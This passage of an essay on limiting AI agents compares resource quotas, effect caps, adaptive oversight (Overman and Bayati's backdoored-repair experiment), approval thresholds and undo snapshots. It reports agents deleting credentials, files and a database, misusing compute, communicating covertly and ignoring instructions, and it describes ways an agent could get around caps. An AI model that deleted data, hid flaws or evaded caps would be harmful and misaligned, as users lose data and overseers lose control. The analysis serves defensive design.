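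As the deadline approached, both agents handed in drafts that their own reviewing tools had rejected, along with a list of what they would do with more time. The researchers then gave them another 24 hours. The agents' behaviour at the limit was close to ideal for safety, because they stopped, reported honestly that the work wasn't good enough, and let people decide whether to give them more time. The researchers found some safety problems in the logs, such as an access token that an agent had published in its code repository, but they report no tampering with a budget.

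GPT-5.6 Sol worked on one of the same questions with the same $3,000 token budget and spent all of it in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours of its time remaining. It spent roughly $60 an hour, compared with about $8 for Opus. Sol spent most of the money trying out ideas and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing, enough for a couple of drafts.

There were too few runs to establish that one model tends to use less of its budget than the other. The set-up may explain part of the difference, because a program restarted GPT-5.6 Sol with a new review of its paper whenever the model stopped before a budget ran out. On PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train language models, other researchers manually told GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

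Having an agent continue until it has used its whole budget makes sense for measuring the most it can do. But an agent that would have stopped after using 40% of its budget will keep acting until it has used the rest, which gives it more chances to do something nobody wanted. An operator who cares about side effects should let an agent stop when it thinks it has finished.

Agents often stop by themselves before they reach a limit. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), where the task is to reproduce astrophysics papers, each agent had up to six hours and five million tokens. Most runs ended before either limit, with the agent claiming that it had succeeded or had met a problem it couldn't solve. So even experiments with hard caps provide little evidence about how agents behave when they reach one.

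### Deleting files to make room

Disk space caps differ from most others because an agent can free up space by deleting data, whereas it can't recover tokens or money it has already spent.

Suppose a sandbox has a disk quota of 10 GB and holds 7 GB of a user's laboratory recordings. The agent's analysis needs 5 GB of temporary files. Once it has written 3 GB, further writes fail. The agent might decide that it no longer needs the recordings it has already analysed, and delete 2 GB of them. If those were the only copies, the quota has caused the user to lose data. Without the quota, the sandbox would have held 12 GB until the agent cleared its temporary files, and the recordings would still exist.

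Agents already misjudge which files are safe to delete. Claude Code, for example, deleted the only copy of a live system's credentials when a user asked it to tidy a folder. If the disk were full, an agent would have a stronger reason to delete such a file, because it would need the space to finish its task.

How much this matters depends on how often ordinary work reaches the limit. As an invented example, suppose that 50 in every 1,000 tasks reach a tight quota, and that the agent deletes something valuable in 2% of those cases. That is one loss per 1,000 tasks. A looser quota that only two in 1,000 tasks reach would lead to one loss per 25,000. The tight quota is worth having only if it prevents more harm than the extra losses cause, which seems unlikely for most users. Among the incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed, destructive operations were about seven times as common as all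 resource failures combined.

A better solution is to keep the quota but apply it only to a working folder, with the user's files stored outside it, so that deleting them frees none of the agent's allowance. The disk also needs enough free space, or deleting the files could still give the agent room to write. Making the user's files read-only is safer still, if the task allows it. Liu and colleagues do this with the standard datasets in their sandbox. Their system also rejects any generated code that calls Python's usual function for deleting a folder and everything in it. A cap on total bytes written would work too, because deleting a file doesn't lower that total.

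Cloud service quotas have the same weakness. If an account may run 64 processors and all of them are in use, an agent with broad permissions could shut down a colleague's machine to make room for its own.

### Written rules and outside caps

Whether an agent asks for more space or deletes recordings depends largely on how its developer trained it. OpenAI publishes how it intends its models to behave in the Model Spec, and announced a reorganised version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). One of the Spec's five central values is to minimise harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

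Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes a new note that tells the model not to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. The Spec also instructs the model to "treat the side effects of its actions as real" unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test or a simulation. This is useful in a sandbox, where an agent that thinks its surroundings are fake has less reason to care which files it deletes. Mowshowitz finds it strange that the rule mentions only side effects, since the direct effects are just as real.

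Another change lets users explicitly override the instruction to "control and communicate side effects". The instruction used to be at the root level, which only OpenAI can change, and is now at the user level. Mowshowitz regrets this but consulted Claude Opus, which answered that it made no practical difference because of what users could already do.

Anthropic has a comparable document, a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. A model with good judgment might handle a full disk well even if no rule mentions disks, but outsiders would find it harder to check whether it had complied.

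Written guidance like this covers harms that no resource cap can prevent, such as a deletion that takes nine seconds, a message sent to the wrong customer or damage to machines the operator doesn't control. But it works only while the model follows it, and models can lose track of instructions during long tasks. In the July 2026 research experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.8 how long its papers could be and how much time to spend exploring ideas first. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later ignored them, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* attributes such lapses partly to the way the framework condenses an agent's history when it grows too long. GPT-5.6 Sol managed its money badly, but a program outside the model tracked its spending and stopped restarting it once the $3,000 was gone.

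A page limit is a trivial rule, and a model may take rules about harm more seriously. Still, a cap outside the model doesn't depend on what the model remembers or how it interprets an instruction. Once the cap makes a write fail, the model's training determines whether the agent stops, asks for space or deletes the recordings. An operator who sets a tight cap therefore relies more on the model's judgment, because the agent will reach the limit more often.

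### Limits on one agent and on a group

The rule against delegation is needed because many caps cover only one agent, not the helpers it might use. Agents have misused hardware that their developers provided for training, so a developer can't assume that an agent will use spare compute only for its task. Agents have also communicated with one another when their developers believed they were isolated. If agents can cooperate, a quota on each one may not limit what they do together.

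In *Agent in a Bottle*, one budget covers both the calls that run the agent and the model calls it makes, so the agent can't increase its allowance by handing work to another model through those calls.

But a shared quota also lets one wasteful agent push all the others to the limit, perhaps in the middle of a delicate task. The operator can reduce this problem by setting both a shared cap and a per-agent cap. If twenty agents share 1,000 calls and none may make more than 100, a single runaway agent can use at most a tenth of the budget, and the group still can't exceed 1,000.

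## Would caps on effects work better than caps on resources?

Unlike the quotas described so far, which limit what an agent uses, an *effect cap* limits what it changes, such as files deleted, database rows altered, messages sent or money moved. In the first grid, no cap on moves could save the vase, because the safe route took more moves than the harmful one. A cap of zero broken vases would save it and still allow the safe route.

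The separation condition also applies to caps on effects. When Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in about 100 seconds, it used very little compute but deleted far more files than most tasks require. A cap of 100 deletions would have stopped it after about a fifth of a second. Effect caps could apply to far more of the recorded damage than resource quotas, since almost a quarter of the incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed were destructive operations. But many of those may have involved only a few deletions, which most caps would allow.

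### A database that refuses unbounded deletions

In the database system MySQL, the statement `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 4121` deletes one order. Without the `WHERE` clause, it deletes every order in the table.

MySQL offers an option called `--safe-updates`, or `--i-am-a-dummy`, to prevent this mistake. With it on, the server rejects any update or deletion that neither selects rows by a *key* (roughly, an indexed column) nor sets a maximum number of rows with LIMIT. In a table of 50,000 orders, where `id` is a key and `note` isn't, it works like this:

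| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| `DELETE FROM orders` | Refused |
| `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 4121` | Deletes one order |
| `DELETE FROM orders WHERE note = 'test'` | Refused, even if only three orders match |
| `DELETE FROM orders LIMIT 50000` | Deletes every order |
| `TRUNCATE orders` | Deletes every order |

The server checks the form of the statement and doesn't count the rows, so it accepts a LIMIT of any size. It also refuses some careful statements. For example, comparing a text column with a number may prevent the database from using the index, which causes an error.

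The blog post *Safe MySQL updates* finds that MySQL's safe-updates option very rarely gets in the way of real work. It recommends TRUNCATE to anyone who wants to empty a table, partly because people are less likely to type it by accident. That makes sense for people, who often just forget part of a statement, but it won't stop an agent that has wrongly concluded that a table is junk, because the agent will use TRUNCATE deliberately.

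The agent may also be able to turn the protection off, because the option changes a setting at the start of each session. MariaDB's *sql_safe_updates*, which documents the same setting in a related database, lists it as off by default and adjustable within a session. To set a limit the agent couldn't turn off, the operator would have to put a separate program between the agent and the database. That program could count the rows each statement would affect and reject TRUNCATE.

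### Limits on email

Google caps effects when it limits business Gmail accounts. In any 24 hours, a user of a paid account can send at most 2,000 messages. Those messages can have at most 10,000 total recipients, including at most 3,000 outside the organization. They can also have at most 3,000 unique recipients, including at most 2,000 outside the organization. For example, five messages to the same ten people count as 50 total recipients and ten unique recipients.

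An account needs several of these limits because agents can go wrong in different ways. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and keeps emailing one customer, the limit on messages stops it, but only after 2,000 emails. That limit would do little against a false announcement to many people, because each message can go to 500 outsiders, so 2,000 messages could reach a million. The limit on different recipients stops the agent after 2,000 outsiders, which it can reach with four messages of 500 recipients each.

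The 24 hours are a rolling window. If the count reset at midnight, an agent could send 2,000 messages just before midnight and another 2,000 just after.

Google sets these limits to keep its systems healthy and accounts safe, and they are far too high to control one agent's mistakes. An operator could set a lower cap, such as three outside recipients per task, but even a cap of one would allow a reply to the wrong customer. In SABench, most of the runs with collateral damage contained exactly one unauthorized change, so counting changes could not have distinguished them from correct work.

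Exceeding a limit also blocks the account from sending email for up to 24 hours. If the agent uses its owner's account, the owner is blocked too, so the agent should have its own account.

### Trading limits and Knight Capital

US law requires brokers that send orders directly to a stock exchange to have effect caps. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, adopted this *market access rule* in November 2010. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers to have controls designed to reject any order that would exceed a pre-set total for a customer or for the firm, has an unreasonable price or size, or looks like a duplicate. These checks happen before the order reaches the market, so they avoid delays like billing lag.

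SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the rule lets each broker choose its own totals, but the broker should be able to show why it chose them and how they meaningfully limit its exposure. The broker must keep checking that the totals are still appropriate. It must also keep exclusive control of these financial limits, so a customer can't raise its own limit, just as an agent can't change the limits on its control group.

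Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had limits that could not stop an order. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's order-routing program, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the market. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had its own effect cap, a counter that stopped it once it had bought or sold all the shares the customer wanted. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test Power Peg again.

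In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but not the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. On 1 August, 212 orders with that flag reached the eighth server, which began sending small orders to the market without counting how many had already been filled.

Within 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

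Several of Knight's controls could have caught this:

- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders.
- Knight's main risk monitor showed trades only after they had happened and relied on a person to watch it. It didn't display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
- A check on prices didn't apply to these 212 orders, and it didn't count orders anyway.
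- An internal system sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

While looking for the fault, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers then started sending unwanted orders too.

If the $2 million limit had blocked new orders, it could have prevented almost all of the loss. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have reached the limit in under a second. At the same ratio of loss to position, Knight would have lost about $140,000. The actual loss would have been somewhat higher, because orders already sent could still have gone through. The limit might also have interrupted ordinary trading, since the account held positions from several sources.

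The SEC also says Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a control that doesn't require anyone to choose a dollar amount. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, the router should never buy more than 1,000. This kind of cap comes from the task itself, so it can be very tight without blocking real work. The same approach would work for some agents' tasks. For example, an agent that refunds an $80 invoice never needs to pay out more than $80.

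Knight's mistake also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some traders paid too much and others too little. In October 2013, the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first enforcement action under the rule.

### A limit that adjusts itself

Overman and Bayati's method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, replaces the fixed limit with one that tightens after harm and loosens after safe actions. It extends attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. The method replaces those goals with *overseers*, which can be any programs that score an action, such as small language models that look for suspicious code.

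At each step, the method works as follows:

1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U for usefulness. One of them is a cautious baseline action, a₀, such as doing nothing.
2. Each overseer i gives every action a score qᵢ. The penalty for an action a is Δ(a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|, the total difference between its scores and those of the baseline.
3. The system takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), where λ sets how cautious it is.
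4. Afterwards, the system learns how much harm the action did, ℓ, from 0 for none to 1 for a full violation. It then changes λ to λ + η(ℓ − α), where α is the violation rate the operator will accept and η controls how fast λ changes.

Suppose α is 5% and η is 0.3. A violation raises λ by 0.285, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel out one violation, so λ stays level when one action in 20, or 5%, is a violation.

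Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions, the average violation rate is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ, and λ̄ is the value at which the system always chooses the baseline. If λ₀ is 0 and λ̄ is 3, the second term is 11/n. The 5% target then guarantees a rate of at most 8.7% after 300 actions and 5.4% after 3,000.

The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. It assumes that the baseline never does harm, that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline, and that the system learns about every violation. A bounded delay in learning about violations adds only a term that shrinks as n grows. But if nobody ever discovers a violation, λ keeps falling as if the action had been safe.

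The main experiment used 300 software repairs from SWE-bench. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three versions with different amounts of effort. The version with the least effort was the baseline. In about half the cases, Sonnet had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough version. Ten calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, served as overseers. Each call included the proposed change and four random files from the project.

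| Setting | Repairs with a hidden flaw | Repairs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but the 5% setting was only 2.3 points more useful than always choosing the minimal repair. It reduced performance less in a text adventure with moral choices, where a 10% target cut the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9% and the average reward fell from 54 to 49.

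Overman and Bayati compared the method with a fixed penalty in a gridworld where the number of animals rose and fell with the seasons. The agent with the fixed penalty was too cautious in winter, when there were few animals to harm, and once waited 33 steps in a row. The agent with the self-adjusting penalty earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed-penalty agent, at about the same overall rate of harm.

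A fixed hard cap has the advantage of limiting the total number of violations. A 5% violation rate allows 500 violations over 10,000 actions, but a cap of 15 stops the agent at the fifteenth. The self-adjusting method also becomes more cautious only after violations occur, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. If the agent at PocketOS had taken 999 harmless actions before its nine-second deletion, its violation rate would have been 0.1%, far below a 5% target. The method therefore suits frequent, minor harms, but a harm that must never happen needs a fixed cap of zero.

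### What a count leaves out

To set an effect cap, someone has to list the effects that count, and an agent can do harm in a way that isn't on the list. MySQL's option covers DELETE but not TRUNCATE. A cap on deleted files wouldn't have stopped the agent that used a script to empty a file to meet its user's request, because the file still existed afterwards. The operator can instead list the permitted effects and block everything else, which is safer but also blocks harmless actions that nobody thought to list.

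The number of deletions is also a poor measure of how much they matter. In the folder with two junk files and the only copy of a live system's credentials, a cap of two deletions would have let the agent delete either both junk files, as it should, or the credentials and one junk file. Separate caps for different kinds of data help, such as 100 temporary files but no databases. A cap of zero on deleting storage volumes would have saved PocketOS's data. But the operator then has to know in advance what is valuable, and resource quotas were attractive partly because they don't require that.

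An agent can also split harm into small steps. If a cap allows 100 deletions per command, an agent can delete 1,000 files with ten commands, perhaps without intending to get around the cap. The market access rule deals with this by requiring brokers to check orders one by one or over a short period, and to limit the total. An operator could likewise cap deletions per command and per task.

### Asking before a large change

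Having a person review unusually large changes reduces many of these problems. Microsoft's Entra Connect, which copies changes in a company's own list of user accounts to the cloud, works this way. If somebody accidentally leaves a whole department out of the copying, the next update will delete that department's accounts from the cloud unless a reviewer catches the mistake.

By default, if an update contains more than 500 deletions, Microsoft Entra Connect stops it before deleting anything. An ordinary quota would have allowed the first 500 deletions and blocked the rest. Entra Connect can avoid this because it prepares the full list of changes first. An administrator gets an email, can review the list, and decides whether to allow the deletions. A related Microsoft service that sets up accounts in other applications also requires an administrator to explicitly allow deletions above a threshold.

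The threshold has to fit the organization. A company with 300 employees could lose every account without reaching a threshold of 500 deletions. Separate updates with 400 deletions each wouldn't trigger it either. To approve a large deletion, the administrator temporarily turns the limit off, so deletions added to the list after the review could also go through. Microsoft warns against leaving the limit off, and advises companies that often make large deletions to raise the threshold instead.

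Reviewing every action takes much more work than reviewing only the rare large ones, and it can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety model that checked each action of an agent on long engineering tasks and rejected those it considered unsafe. The checks markedly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed with GPT-5.4, but made little difference with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

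*Delayed deletion* lets the agent work without waiting for approval. When the agent deletes a file, the system moves it to a holding area that the agent can't empty, and a separate program deletes it permanently after, say, seven days. PocketOS would have noticed its missing database long before then, but a week may be too short for a user to miss a file they need only once a year. A mail system could similarly hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. Some actions lose their value if delayed, such as buying shares at the current price.

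### Undoing the damage

A *snapshot* records the state of a workspace so that somebody can restore it later. It protects against harm that nobody listed, because it restores an emptied file as easily as a deleted one. It can also undo a change to one important file or a thousand small changes.

Zhuang and colleagues' system records the changes to an agent's files each time the model makes a decision, and stores these snapshots outside the workspace. The agent can then return to an earlier point with a summary of what went wrong. In their tests, agents that could do this completed more tasks than those that couldn't. So unlike a tight quota, snapshots can make an agent both safer and more useful.

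Restoring the files doesn't restore everything, though. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that programs still running in the sandbox keep their old memory, which may no longer match the restored files. Zhuang and colleagues' system can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, so it couldn't have restored PocketOS's database or recalled an email sent to the wrong customer.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, extend undo to some outside services. Their system takes snapshots of both the files and the running programs in the sandbox, and sends the agent's requests to outside services through a proxy. When the agent changes a database, for example, the proxy does the following:

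1. It saves the rows that the statement is about to change or delete.
2. It runs the statement.
3. It records which rows the statement affected, including any new ones.
4. If somebody later wants to go back, it restores the saved rows and deletes the new ones, starting with the most recent change.

The database carries out the first three steps as a single operation, so it can't make the change without also saving the old rows. In tests on system and database administration tasks, all of this added only 1% to 3% to the time taken.

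The proxy rejects any request that it can't make reversible. This partly solves the problem of listing harmful effects, because the operator doesn't have to think of them in advance. But somebody has to write an undo method for each service, and Guo and colleagues' prototype has one only for databases. A strict version of the rule would also stop an agent from sending any email, because an email can't be undone once the recipient has read it.

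Undoing an agent's actions also becomes less reliable when other people change the same data. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the part of the service the agent works on. Suppose an agent changes a price from $10 to $100, and a clerk then corrects it to $12. Undoing the agent's change could restore the old $10 price and erase the clerk's correction.

### Undo needs disk space

Every way of keeping old data takes up storage, which a disk quota is meant to limit. Suppose a workspace holds 10 GB and has a quota of 12 GB. A full second copy would bring the total to 20 GB, so the copying would fail after 2 GB. Sending the copy to another machine would take ten days with a network quota of 1 GB a day.

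A *copy-on-write* snapshot, which Guo and colleagues use for files, needs much less space. At first it takes up almost nothing, because the snapshot and the current files share the same data. When the agent rewrites part of a file, the system writes the new data elsewhere and keeps the old data for the snapshot. If both count towards the quota, this is what happens:

| Step | Current files | Old data kept for the snapshot | Total |
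|---|---|---|---|
| Take the snapshot | 10 GB | 0 GB | 10 GB |
| Rewrite 1.5 GB | 10 GB | 1.5 GB | 11.5 GB |
| Rewrite another 0.5 GB | 10 GB | 2 GB | 12 GB |
| Try to rewrite more | 10 GB | 2 GB | 12 GB, and the write fails |
| Delete an unchanged 3 GB file | 7 GB | 5 GB | 12 GB |

The snapshot fits until the agent has rewritten 2 GB. After that, the agent can't free space by deleting its user's files, because the snapshot keeps their contents. But it could still free space by deleting the snapshot, so only the operator should be able to delete it.

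If the operator counts snapshots separately from the agent's quota, the agent can use its full quota for work. One snapshot of a 10 GB workspace takes up at most 10 GB, but snapshots taken before every command can take up far more. If the agent rebuilds a program 20 times and rewrites 1 GB of output each time, the old versions take up about 20 GB.

The operator also has to decide what happens when the snapshot storage is full. Deleting the oldest snapshots keeps the agent running, but a faulty script could then destroy the backups. If it rewrote 100 MB a second while the system kept taking snapshots, it would fill 20 GB in 200 seconds and push out the last good copy of the user's files. Refusing further changes protects that copy, though it stops the agent's work.

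A cap on total bytes written would let the operator work out in advance how much storage is needed to keep every version of every file until the task is over. If the workspace starts with 10 GB and the agent may write at most 20 GB, all the data that ever exists there comes to at most 30 GB. The operator needs slightly more disk space than that to allow for the system's own records.
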